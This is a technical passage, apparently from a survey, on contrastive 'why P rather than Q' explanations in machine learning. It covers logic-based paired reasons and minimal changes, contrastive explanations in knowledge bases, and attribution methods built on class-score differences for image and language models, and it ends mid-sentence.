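A feature can belong in the context χ without distinguishing the fact from the foil. Geibinger and colleagues give the example of asking why one animal is a cat while another is a dog. Neither animal can fly, so "cannot fly" doesn't separate them, but a classifier may need that feature to tell cats and dogs from crows. In that case, it goes in χ.

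### Two definitions for one instance

Let S be the instance's description, P the fact and Q the foil. A *counterfactual contrastive explanation* is a triple (θ, θ′, χ) that meets four conditions:

1. S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ P ∧ ¬Q, and θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬P ∧ Q.
2. θ′ ∧ χ is satisfiable if and only if S is.
3. size(θ) + size(θ′) + size(χ) is as small as possible.
4. Among triples that tie on condition 3, size(χ) is as large as possible.

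The first condition requires the reason for the fact to be true of the instance and to guarantee the fact without the foil, while the reason for the foil must guarantee the foil without the fact. The second condition rules out contradictions. A description is *satisfiable* if some instance could fit it. No instance fits "has a pouch and has no pouch", so this description logically entails every property. Without the second condition, it would be a very short reason for any foil.

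The *size* of a formula is the number of times features occur in it, so "pouch ∧ ¬small" has size 2 and an empty formula has size 0. Condition 3 keeps out irrelevant features. It also favors sharing to some extent, because a feature in χ counts only once even if both reasons need it. Condition 4 then moves as much as possible into the shared context.

A *counterfactual difference* meets the same conditions with one change. Instead of S ⊨ θ ∧ χ, it requires

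S ≡ θ ∧ χ,

which means that S and θ ∧ χ entail each other. So θ and χ together have to describe the whole instance, rather than just enough of it to guarantee the fact. Geibinger and colleagues introduced this definition because the shortest reasons for two classes don't always reveal the smallest change from one to the other. The two definitions can be called the *reasons version* and the *difference version*.

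For the bee the two versions agree, since only a full description guarantees "Bee". For the pelican they don't.

### Both versions applied to the pelican

The table gives the output of each version for "Why a pelican rather than a seagull?", along with another candidate that Geibinger and colleagues mention:

| | Special to the fact (θ) | Special to the foil (θ′) | Shared context (χ) | Total size |
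|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons version | pouch | no pouch, small, grey wing | nothing | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 |
| Rejected candidate | pouch | no pouch, small | white body, webbed feet | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| Difference version | pouch | small | not both small and pouched; white body, webbed feet, no grey wing | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |

According to the reasons version, the bird is a pelican because it has a pouch, and it would have been a seagull if it had been small, with a grey wing and no pouch. This is true, but the bird didn't need a grey wing to be a seagull. It already has a white body and webbed feet, which would have been enough in place of the grey wing.

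The extra change appears because condition 3 measures the length of the reasons, not their distance from the bird. Under rule 2, a bird can finish qualifying as a seagull with either a grey wing, which is one feature, or a white body and webbed feet, which are two. This bird already has the white body and webbed feet and lacks the grey wing, but that doesn't affect the total length. Sharing would reduce the total only if the reason for "pelican" also needed those two features, and it needs only the pouch. The two reasons therefore have nothing in common, because the definition puts length first and uses sharing only to break ties.

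This answer gives the shortest correct description of what makes a bird a seagull, but someone who read it as advice on how to turn a pelican into a seagull would change too much. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) similarly distinguishes explanations that identify which parts of an instance must change from those that give feature values leading directly to a different decision. It finds that the two kinds satisfy different sets of axioms and so convey different information.

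The difference version alters only the pouch and the size, but its output is hard to read. A more natural way to write the same answer would be

θ = pouch ∧ ¬small

θ′ = ¬pouch ∧ small

χ = white ∧ webbed ∧ ¬grey.

This also has a total size of 7, but its context has size 3. The official output wins under condition 4 because its context has size 5. That context includes the clause "not both small and pouched", which is true of the actual pelican and of the imagined seagull. The clause implies that a bird with a pouch is large and that a small bird has no pouch. So it counts as shared, even though half of the difference between the birds depends on it. A reader looking only at θ and θ′ would see "pouch" contrasted with "small", which isn't a sensible comparison. Geibinger and colleagues avoid the problem when they put the answer into words, and in their case studies they require each part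 to be a plain list of feature values.

Neither version returns the rejected candidate, which is arguably the best of the three. It alters only the pouch and the size, and it also shows that the white body and webbed feet would have counted towards "seagull", which a bare minimal change leaves out. The difference version mentions those features too, but it adds the absence of a grey wing, which is irrelevant to both classifications. A rule that ranked answers first by the number of altered features and then by the size of the answer would select the rejected candidate.

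### When the context holds something fixed

The tie-breaking rule has more effect when we ask the question the other way round. For example, we can ask why the small seagull with no pouch, a white body, webbed feet and a grey wing is a seagull rather than a pelican. Its shortest sufficient reason is that it has no pouch, is small and has a grey wing. The shortest reason for "pelican" is having a pouch. Together, the two reasons have size 4, the smallest possible.

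We can write this pair in more than one way. The small size and the grey wing could stay in θ, since only the seagull needs them. But a small bird with a grey wing and a pouch is also a pelican, so we can move both features to χ without increasing the total. Condition 4 therefore gives

θ = ¬pouch

θ′ = pouch

χ = small ∧ grey.

This answer is very close to what Lipton called fixing. It holds the bird's size and wing constant and identifies the pouch as what makes the difference. It could still mislead someone who thinks χ lists what both classes require, because a bird with a pouch is a pelican whatever its size or wing. The context contains what the two imagined cases share, and perhaps only some of that is part of the reason for the foil.

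### What the size rules guarantee

The definitions allow a reason to be any formula, including one with "or" in it. Geibinger and colleagues prove that this freedom makes little difference when S is a list of feature values, because each full reason then amounts to a list of feature values under either version. They assume that each part of the answer is in *conjunctive normal form*, a series of conditions joined by "and", each of which may consist of alternatives joined by "or".

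Suppose one of θ's conditions is "pouch or small". The condition must be true of the pelican, so at least one alternative must be true of it, in this case the pouch. Replacing the condition with "pouch" gives a shorter formula that is still true of the bird and still guarantees the class, because it is stronger than the original. The original therefore couldn't have been the shortest. The argument for the foil is similar. An "or" can remain in χ, as it does in the difference version's answer for the pelican, but it disappears once we combine χ with θ or θ′.

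If S gives a value for every feature, the difference version offers a stronger guarantee. Its reason for the foil then describes one complete alternative instance, and no other instance with the foil and without the fact differs from the original in fewer features. This follows from counting. Suppose there are n features and the alternative changes k of them. Each changed feature must occur at least twice in the answer, once with its old value and once with its new one, and every other feature must occur at least once. The total size is therefore at least

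2k + (n − k) = n + k,

and simply listing the values achieves this minimum. Since n is fixed, the smallest answer is the one with the fewest changes. The pelican has five features and needs two changes, which gives the total of 7.

The changed features form one of the shortest minimal changes when the foil is just "not P", and a shortest targeted change when the foil is a named class. The earlier methods would therefore find any change that the difference version finds, but the difference version also shows the reader the old values, the new values and everything that stays the same. The reasons version doesn't guarantee a shortest change, as the unnecessary grey wing shows.

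### How hard the answers are to find

The size rules make the best answer hard to compute in general. Researchers usually study how hard such a problem is by turning it into a yes-or-no question, in this case whether an answer of total size at most k exists.

A problem belongs to the class *NP* if anyone with the right evidence can quickly confirm a "yes" answer. For paired reasons, the obvious evidence would be the triple itself, but to confirm that a triple works, we also have to check that every instance that fits θ ∧ χ has the fact and lacks the foil. If the reason leaves 50 yes-or-no features open, there are about a quadrillion such instances. One counterexample is enough to reject the triple, but no known method can always show quickly that none exists.

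So the question has the form "Is there a triple such that, for every instance, ...?" Problems of this form make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, written Σ₂ᵖ. NP is the first level, and each higher level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Geibinger and colleagues prove that simplified versions of both their single-instance problems are complete for the second level, meaning they belong to it and are at least as hard as anything else in it. In the simplified problems, S and each part of the answer must be lists of feature values, though S may leave some features unspecified. They leave open how hard the unsimplified problems are.

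Their proof starts from a standard Σ₂ᵖ problem, which asks whether we can choose truth values for some variables p so that a formula is true whatever values other variables q take. For each p, they create two features, one for "true" and one for "false", and they use an instance that has none of these features. The foil requires at least one feature from each pair and requires the formula to be true. The size limit leaves room to add exactly one feature per pair, so a short enough answer has to choose a truth value for each p, and these choices have to make the formula true whatever values the q variables take.

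This proof depends on the instance's description leaving the q's open. If S specifies every feature, the difference version becomes easier, because its answer is then a complete alternative instance. We can check a proposed answer by running the classifier on it and counting the changes, so deciding whether a suitable answer exists is in NP. The reasons version doesn't benefit in the same way, because its reasons mention only some of the features and must hold whatever the rest are.

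### Three decision trees

Geibinger and colleagues implemented their definitions in *answer set programming*, where a user writes rules describing a problem and a solver finds the solutions. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) illustrates the method with a program in which an old donkey either becomes a musician or is sold, and the solver can find both outcomes. Geibinger and colleagues' program for paired reasons generates candidates for the three formulas, checks the required entailments and gives preference to smaller answers.

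The case studies use three well-known datasets, on iris flowers, wines and types of glass. For each one, Geibinger and colleagues trained a decision tree on 80% of the data and kept the smallest depth that gave the best accuracy on the rest. They turned each test in the tree, such as "petal length is at most 2.45 cm", into a yes-or-no feature. Then they picked two classes and one instance at random and ran both versions. The sizes below come from counting the features in their answers:

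| Dataset | Features describing the instance | Size, reasons version | Size, difference version | Features altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Wine | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Glass | 7 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

In all three cases, the two versions alter the same features, so the problem with the grey wing doesn't arise. Geibinger and colleagues find the reasons version more informative because it leaves out unnecessary features. Its advantage is largest for the glass, where the difference version lists all seven features. But we can't tell from three randomly chosen instances how often the versions would disagree in practice.

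They also computed a *global* answer for each pair of classes, which compares the classes without reference to any instance. Here θ ∧ χ must be equivalent to having the fact without the foil, and θ′ ∧ χ to having the foil without the fact. A shorter kind of global answer, the *minimal separator*, gives one condition that everything in one class meets and nothing in the other does. For pelicans and seagulls, the minimal separator is the pouch. Small size doesn't separate them, because every seagull is small but some pelicans are too.

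The global answer for the irises is useful for checking the single-instance answer, because it contains the full rules for the two species, *versicolor* and *virginica*. Both need petals longer than 2.45 cm. The rest depends on the petal length:

- If the petals are at most 4.75 cm long, the flower is a versicolor if they are at most 1.65 cm wide and a virginica if they are wider.
- If the petals are longer than 4.75 cm, a fourth test decides. A flower that passes it is a versicolor, and one that fails it is a virginica.

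The chosen flower has petals between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide, and it passes the fourth test, so the tree classifies it as a versicolor. The formulas in both versions' answers change only the petal width, but the accompanying text says that the flower would have been a virginica if its petal *length* had been more than 4.75 cm. Geibinger and colleagues repeat this sentence in the published version. This is a mistake, because a flower with longer petals would go to the fourth test, pass it and still be a versicolor. The correct condition is a petal *width* of more than 1.65 cm.

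In the wine case, the shared context contains two features, but neither is necessary for the foil class, whose rule mentions only two other features. In the glass case, one of the two features in the context is unnecessary for the foil. As with the small seagull, these features belong to the reason for the fact, and condition 4, the tie-breaking rule, moved them into the context because they could stay the same in the alternative. Both classes' reasons need the whole context only in the iris case.

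Turning measurements into yes-or-no features can also produce impossible answers. A petal at most 2.45 cm long is also at most 4.75 cm long, but the definitions treat these as two independent features. Unless the class formulas rule out impossible combinations, an answer could describe a petal that is both at most 2.45 cm long and more than 4.75 cm long. The iris answer happens to avoid this.

### One person and two classes in a knowledge base

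Mahmood and colleagues apply a similar idea to description logics, where an individual has no fixed list of features. A *knowledge base* contains general rules and statements about individuals. In their hiring example, it also includes the rule that anyone who publishes in a theoretical field is a theorist, and the fact that mathematics is such a field. Bob publishes in mathematics, so he is a theorist. The contrastive question is why he is a theorist rather than an AI expert.

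Their method first answers each half of the question separately. A *justification* for the fact is a minimal set of statements in the knowledge base that proves it. For Bob, this set contains the rule about theorists and the statements that he publishes in mathematics and that mathematics is a theoretical field. An *abductive hypothesis* for the foil is a minimal set of extra statements about individuals that would prove it without causing a contradiction. There are several for Bob, who would be an AI expert if he published in machine learning, if he worked in machine learning, or if mathematics were a field of AI.

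Mahmood and colleagues first try a literal reading of Lipton's condition. They take the justification for the fact and the hypothesis for the foil, and remove whatever the two have in common. But the two sets can't overlap, because the knowledge base contains every statement in the justification and none in the hypothesis. The subtraction therefore removes nothing, and the answer is just the union of the two sets.

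As in the hiring example, the literal reading can also leave out true statements that the foil would depend on. If the missing statement is that mathematics is a field of AI, the answer wouldn't include the rule that publishing in a field of AI makes someone an AI expert.

Their own definition therefore has three parts:

- **For the fact:** true statements that help prove the fact and have no match in the reason for the foil.
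- **For the foil, present:** true statements that would help prove the foil and have no match in the reason for the fact.
- **For the foil, missing:** the statements in the abductive hypothesis.

Two statements match if they are identical or become identical when we swap the names of the two individuals or the two classes. (As printed, the definition keeps a statement if the other reason lacks either the statement itself *or* its renamed version. The examples work only if it must lack both.)

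If the missing statement is that mathematics is a field of AI, the answer for Bob is:

| Part | Statements |
|---|---|
| For the fact | Anyone who publishes in a theoretical field is a theorist. Mathematics is a theoretical field. |
| For the foil, present | Anyone who publishes in a field of AI is an AI expert. |
| For the foil, missing | Mathematics is a field of AI. |

This makes the comparison clear, but it no longer mentions Bob. Both reasons use the statement that he publishes in mathematics, so the method removes it, yet a reader needs it to see what the status of mathematics has to do with him. Mahmood and colleagues made the same complaint about the literal reading in the hiring example. Their definition solves the problem there because the statement about Bob has no match among the statements about Alice, but the problem returns when both reasons are about Bob. Geibinger and colleagues'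 format would keep the statement as shared context.

### Choosing between answers, and handling contradictions

Bob's question has several other answers. If the missing statement is that he publishes in machine learning, the two reasons share no statements, and the answer contains six statements instead of four. Another answer is just that "Bob is an AI expert" is missing, which is correct but useless.

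Mahmood and colleagues propose choosing the answer with the lowest *divergence*, the number of statements on either side that have no match on the other. For Alice and Bob, they prefer the answer in which the missing statement is that Bob publishes in machine learning, because this matches what Alice does and gives a divergence of 0. The alternative, in which Bob only works in machine learning, has a divergence of 4.

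This puts similarity ahead of length, whereas Geibinger and colleagues put length first. Mahmood and colleagues construct a case where the choice matters. One individual belongs to a class both because it has two particular properties and because it has n others. The foil is a second individual that can't have the first two properties. One answer contains four statements, but its two sides differ. Another lists all n properties for the first individual and the same n for the second, which gives a divergence of 0 however large n is. With n = 20, this second answer would contain 40 statements, and most readers would surely prefer the one with four.

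Divergence doesn't help much with Bob's question either. The answer about the status of mathematics and the useless answer each have a divergence of 4 and contain four statements, so neither divergence nor the number of statements distinguishes them.

Adding the missing statements can contradict the knowledge base. Suppose it also says that nobody is both a theorist and an AI expert. Then no consistent addition can make Bob an AI expert, since he is already a theorist. In such cases, the answer gets a fourth part, the *conflict set*, which is a minimal set of existing statements about individuals that we would have to delete to add the missing ones without contradiction. A classifier doesn't need a conflict set, because changing a bird's pouch feature to "no pouch" automatically replaces the old value.

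For the hiring example, Mahmood and colleagues list two conflicting statements, that Bob publishes in mathematics and that mathematics is a theoretical field. By their definition, deleting either one is enough to remove the contradiction. But if the missing statement is that mathematics is a field of AI, deleting "Bob publishes in mathematics" would also remove the only thing that would have made him an AI expert. *Can You Tell the Difference?*, by Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, gives a related definition for two individuals that avoids this problem by protecting all the statements about individuals that the foil relies on.

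### Computing answers from real knowledge bases

Questions about one individual and two classes are harder to answer than questions about two individuals and one class. To explain why Alice and not Bob was hired, a program can find a justification for Alice, replace her name with Bob's and see which of the resulting statements are missing. Mahmood and colleagues prove that this gives an answer with a divergence of 0, and does so in a reasonable amount of time in EL, a simple description logic without negation. For a question about two classes, replacing "theorist" with "AI expert" doesn't produce a reason in the same way, because different rules may govern the two classes. Even in EL, deciding whether such a question has an answer below a given size is NP-complete. In ALC, a richer logic with negation, the problem is ExpTime-complete, so the time any program needs can grow exponentially in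 the worst case.

Comparing two individuals can also make an explanation much simpler. Mahmood and colleagues describe a fact that takes n steps to prove, with two options at each step, so ten steps allow 1,024 different justifications. If the foil is the same fact about another individual, the steps are the same for both and cancel out. The only smallest explanation is then that the first individual has the property at the start of the chain and the second doesn't.

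Their experiments cover only questions about two individuals. They began with about 100 published knowledge bases and kept the 41 that had no more than 10,000 statements. For each one, a program made up five questions, choosing a class, an individual in it and a related individual outside it. The results count only statements about individuals, since both reasons use the same rules:

| Measure | Average | Range |
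|---|---|---|
| Statements for the fact | 1.35 | 1 to 4 |
| Statements for the foil, present | 0.35 | 0 to 2 |
| Statements for the foil, missing | 1.00 | 0 to 2 |
| Running time (milliseconds) | 392 | 24 to 3,854 |
| Shared statements | 13.5% | not reported |
| Answers that caused a conflict | 4% | not reported |

The answers were short and quick to compute. The range for missing statements is puzzling because a foil must, by definition, lack at least one. The low proportion of shared statements also suggests that the program's questions often lacked the "largely similar history" that Lipton wanted. A person who asks why Alice got a job and Bob didn't has probably noticed how alike they are, while the program only checked that the two individuals in each question were related in some way. Mahmood and colleagues leave questions like the one about Bob's two classes for future work, along with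 a study of whether people prefer these answers to ordinary justifications.

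## Answering with the difference between two class scores

Minimal changes and paired reasons treat the output as all or nothing, so a bird either is a pelican or isn't. But a neural network gives every class a number, the *class score* or logit, and outputs the class with the highest score. To answer "Why P rather than Q?", we can therefore ask how much each feature of the input contributed to P's lead over Q. An *attribution* divides a number among the features in this way. Here we attribute the score of P minus the score of Q, so whatever supports both classes equally cancels out.

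### A linear example

Suppose a classifier looks at three features, each with the value 1 if the bird has it and 0 if not. To get a class's score, it multiplies each value by that class's weight for the feature and adds up the results. Our pelican has a pouch and webbed feet and is large, so all three values are 1 and each weight is also the feature's contribution:

| Feature | Pelican | Seagull | Crow | Pelican minus seagull | Pelican minus crow |
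|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouch | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Webbed feet | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Large | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | −2 | 5 | 8 |

The webbed feet add 2 points to the pelican score, more than the bird's size does. But they also add 2 points to the seagull score, so they don't help explain why the bird is a pelican rather than a seagull. If the foil is a crow, the feet matter as much as the pouch.

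We can't tell from a zero in the difference column alone whether a feature is irrelevant to both classes or supports both equally. A score difference drops a feature that both classes need, whereas Geibinger and colleagues' paired reasons can keep it in the shared context.

A large contribution also doesn't mean that removing the feature would change the class. Without its pouch, the bird would still score 2 points higher for its current class than for seagull. If it were also small, the two scores would be tied.

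The contributions also depend on how we code the features. If we recorded size as "small", which would be 0 for this bird, and adjusted the weights to keep every score the same, size would contribute nothing. An attribution therefore compares the fact with the foil and also the input with a *baseline*, which here is a bird whose features are all 0.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, give a simple argument for attributing differences instead of single scores. Suppose we add 10 to the weight of webbed feet for all three classes. Every score rises by 10, so the differences between the scores stay the same, and so do the classifier's predictions and probabilities. But webbed feet now account for 12 of the pelican score's 16 points, which makes them look like the main reason for the classification.

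### The contrast inside an ordinary probability

Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function. If z(k) is the score of class k, the probability of P is

p(P) = exp z(P) / Σₖ exp z(k),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Dividing p(P) by p(Q) removes the sum, which leaves

log [p(P) / p(Q)] = z(P) − z(Q).

The score difference is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. Van Fraassen thought a good answer should favour the fact over its alternatives, but he proposed no exact measure of favouring. The score difference is a natural candidate for that measure when explaining a network's output against a single foil.

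Many attribution methods use the *gradient* of an output, written ∇, which lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes. To find the gradient for "Why P?", we take the logarithm of the softmax formula,

log p(P) = z(P) − log Σₖ exp z(k),

and differentiate it:

∇ log p(P) = ∇z(P) − Σₖ p(k) ∇z(k).

Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can write ∇z(P) as Σₖ p(k) ∇z(P) and combine the two terms:

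∇ log p(P) = Σₖ p(k) ∇[z(P) − z(k)].

The gradient of P's log-probability is an average of the gradients of the differences between P's score and each class's score, weighted by the classes' probabilities. (The difference between P and itself is zero.) An attribution for "Why P?" that starts from the probability is therefore already contrastive, although the network's probabilities determine how much each foil counts.

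For our bird, the probabilities are about 0.993 for pelican, 0.0067 for seagull and 0.0003 for crow, so the seagull has about 95% of the weight among the alternatives. The pouch, webbed feet and size therefore contribute in the proportions 3 : 0.14 : 2, which is almost the same as the answer to "Why a pelican rather than a seagull?". These proportions would mislead someone asking about crows, because they understate how much the feet distinguish a pelican from a crow.

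With only two classes, the sum has a single term left:

∇ log p(P) = p(Q) ∇[z(P) − z(Q)].

The factor p(Q) scales all the features equally, and only one class could have been the foil, so naming the foil adds nothing to the explanation.

### Contrasting with all the other classes

Interest in score differences grew partly because attributions of single scores often failed to distinguish one class from another. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with a class score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applied it to a picture of a zebra and an elephant. The heat maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were the same and covered both animals. The paper's contrastive version highlighted only the zebra when the class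 was "zebra".

Wang and Wang generalised the idea by subtracting from the attribution for P a weighted sum of the attributions for all the other classes, where class s has the weight p(s) / (1 − p(P)). They prove that, for gradient methods, attributing P's probability instead of its score gives the same result up to scale, so a program doesn't have to compute a separate attribution for each class. Attributing the logarithm of p(P) / (1 − p(P)) gives the same weights, so the method answers "Why P rather than not P?", which is how Gijsbers reads the plain question. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) includes a variant whose gradient uses these weights and another that subtracts the plain average of the other scores.

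In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network shown a photograph of a black-footed albatross gave a probability of 0.731 to "northern fulmar", a similar seabird, and 0.221 to the albatross. They used GradCAM, which makes heat maps from the activity of a network's late layers. The ordinary heat maps for the two species both highlighted the bird itself. Blurring the areas that counted against "albatross" in the ordinary map should have raised that class's probability, but lowered it to below 0.05. Blurring the areas chosen with the weighted contrast raised it to 0.835.

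They then tested photographs of 200 bird species, using only those in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. On average, this second class had 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. Blurring everything except the areas that supported the second class raised its share to 41% when the areas were identified by ordinary GradCAM, and to 78% when they were identified by the contrastive version.

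Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and got 46% and 76%. They found mistakes in the original paper's description of another experiment, including a faulty equation, but confirmed its main results. They also call these results unsurprising, since the test measures changes in probability and the contrastive method works from the probability.

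The advantage mostly disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues used photographs with one dominant class. The top class had an average probability of 0.985. Keeping only the areas that supported it changed this to 0.981 with ordinary GradCAM and 0.979 with the contrastive version. The remaining probability is often spread over many unlikely classes, and they think the attributions for these classes largely cancel out, leaving little to subtract. They note that contrasting the predicted class with the correct one could still help when the network is confidently wrong.

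Wang and Wang object to subtracting only the most likely rival's attribution because this gives the top two classes exactly opposite heat maps and ignores the third class. That is a fault if the question is why the bird is a pelican rather than anything else. But if someone has named the rival, subtracting only that rival's attribution is correct, and the maps should be opposites because z(P) − z(Q) and z(Q) − z(P) differ only in sign.

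### Naming one foil for a text

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, developed a method for a single named foil. A typical text classifier converts a text into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer computes each class score by multiplying h by that class's list of weights, w. The difference between two scores is therefore u·h, where

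u = w(P) − w(Q).

We can think of h as a point in a space with many dimensions and u as a direction in that space. Moving the point at right angles to u changes both scores by the same amount, so it makes no difference to the contrast. Jacovi and colleagues discard everything in h except its component along u:

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u.

To test a feature, they remove it, for example by masking a word, and see how much this lowers

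p(P) / (p(P) + p(Q)),

which is the probability of P if P and Q are the only options. This quantity depends only on the score difference, and the projection leaves that difference unchanged. In effect, the test measures how much a feature contributes to P's lead over Q.

In one application of the test, a network reads short biographies and chooses among 27 professions. Masking names and pronouns lowered the network's preference for "paralegal" over "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points, but its preference for "paralegal" over "composer" by only 0.02 points. In the data, 9% of the paralegals were men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. The network was using names and pronouns, which usually indicate gender, to separate two similar jobs, and an explanation with "composer" as the foil would have missed this.

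A second network predicted whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such networks often predict that a sentence follows if it repeats the other's words. Jacovi and colleagues removed information about this overlap from h. This lowered the network's preference for "follows" over "neither" by 0.433 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its preference for "follows" over "contradicts" by only 0.006. Overlap is thus a reason for the answer "follows" only when the foil is "neither".

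They also looked for the most important words in some of this network's mistakes, with and without a foil. The words they found without a foil matched those they found with one of the foils, usually the correct answer. They suggest that an explanation without a foil may contain an implicit contrast, as we would expect from the softmax derivation.

### Choosing one word out of thousands

A language model has many more options, because it picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution gives most of the credit to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing". The important word is "dog" if we ask why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying",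 and "stop" if the foil is "walking".

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. The simplest to follow is *erasure*, which deletes an input word i and measures the effect on both candidates:

[q(P) − q(P without i)] − [q(Q) − q(Q without i)].

Here q is the model's output for a candidate word. A high value means that deleting word i lowers the fact's score relative to the foil's. The other two methods use the gradient of q(P) − q(Q), which is faster because it doesn't require rerunning the model for each deleted word.

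To check the answers, they used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the correct word. For instance, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" needs "themselves" rather than "herself" because of the word "teenagers". Across twelve sets of such pairs, the contrastive methods generally ranked the decisive word higher than the ordinary methods did, and the ordinary methods didn't always beat random scores. For most methods, the contrastive advantage grew with the distance between the decisive word and the predicted word.

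They also ran a test with ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and had to guess which one GPT-2 had preferred. Each student worked through ten pairs of words, with 40 sentences for each pair. For each pair, they saw either no explanation or the input words coloured according to one of four methods, chosen at random. The model was right in half of the examples, so guessing the correct word would not help. The 4,000 answers gave these results:

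| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct when the model was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions were significantly better, but they raised accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. Even with a contrastive explanation, the students did little better than chance when the model was wrong. The task also suited contrastive explanations, since the students had to choose between the two words that those explanations compared.

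### Newer work on images

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses score differences to tell similar species apart. An ordinary heat map for a blue grosbeak highlights its blue body, but another blue bird, the grandala, would get almost the same map. Attributing the difference between the two scores moves the highlight to the wings, where the species differ. To represent the grandala, the method needs only the network's weights for that class, not a picture.

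The foil changes the answer in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples. The ordinary map for a yellow bird highlights its neck and chest, which three similar species share. When they compare the bird with each of those species in turn, the highlight moves to the wing, the head and the back.

Their formula is z(P) − γz(Q), where γ sets the strength of the comparison. They set γ to 0.6 by default and average over the three most similar classes. At that strength, shared evidence only partly cancels. For example, webbed feet would still contribute 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 when the pelican is compared with the seagull.

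Zhang and colleagues found a modest improvement over ordinary GradCAM. They masked the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how much more the probability of the right class fell than the probability of the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this difference was 0.174 with GradCAM and 0.192 with their method. A more common test, which uses only the right class, showed almost no difference between the methods.

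Heat maps show where in an image a network's evidence lies, but not what that evidence is. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the score difference among concepts instead of pixels. For each class, their program finds ten concepts, which are recurring patterns in the activity of one of the network's last layers. People can interpret each pattern by looking at the parts of images that show it. The program then calculates how much each pattern adds to or subtracts from P's lead over Q.

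One example examines what distinguishes a beagle from an English foxhound for a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object and often confuses the two. One concept that was very important for "beagle" in general mattered much less in this comparison. Another had a strong negative value, so it counted towards the foxhound even though it came from the program's list of beagle concepts.

Visser and colleagues also report each concept's effect on the two scores separately, which shows whether a concept with no effect on the difference affects neither class or supports both. Several of the important beagle concepts also raised the foxhound score, so their effects on the difference largely cancelled out. When the foil was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

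To check the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the score difference more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over the ordinary ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil, because an ordinary ranking can't show which concepts do so. They advise caution about the exact sizes of the contributions, because ten concepts reproduce the network's activity only approximately.

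Some methods with similar names answer different questions. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a method for finding tumours in tissue images, contrasts the input with a reference input instead of contrasting two classes. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) explains why a picture shows a teapot rather than a vase by finding the most similar picture of a vase and listing the concepts that appear in only one of the two. This compares two instances instead of explaining one, so a different picture of a vase could give a different answer.

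### Finding out why a language model made a mistake

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use score differences to study the errors that language models make on standard tests. They take the first wrong token as the fact and a token that would have steered the model towards a correct response as the foil. They collected 926 failures on instruction-following, agentic, mathematics and programming tasks, mostly from small models in the Qwen3 series.

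In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing one, though it did in a version with 4 billion parameters. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common problem in all four tests. Masking the highest-ranked input tokens, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

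The method explained most errors in three of the tests but left many mathematical errors unexplained. For example, the model wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit after "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4". Knowing which input tokens favoured the 0 doesn't explain what went wrong in the calculation.

Tan and colleagues also had trouble finding suitable foils. They required that replacing the wrong token with the foil lead to a correct answer, and that the model score the wrong token more than 1 point above the foil, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable. Only about a fifth of the failures met both conditions. They leave errors that build up over several steps to future work, since a contrast between two single tokens may not capture them.

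### How often the foil makes a difference

Researchers gave many of these examples to illustrate what a contrast can do. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared contrastive and ordinary explanations more systematically in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* and found that they were usually very similar.

The experiments used four collections of English texts: two of sentences with a positive or negative tone, one of biographies of people in five medical occupations, and one of encyclopaedia articles about eight classes of animals. They also used three kinds of language model (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5), each trained in three sizes, and three attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation. The ordinary version of each method attributed the score of the predicted class, and the contrastive version attributed the difference between that score and the score of a foil.

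For the positive and negative sentences, the two versions were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99. The softmax derivation doesn't fully explain this, because Eberle and colleagues attributed scores, not probabilities. But in a two-class network, training changes the final weights of the classes by equal and opposite amounts. If the weights start near zero, one score ends up close to the negative of the other, so the difference is about twice the score.

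With more classes, the results depended on the model. These are the correlations between the two versions' rankings of the words, across the three sizes of each model:

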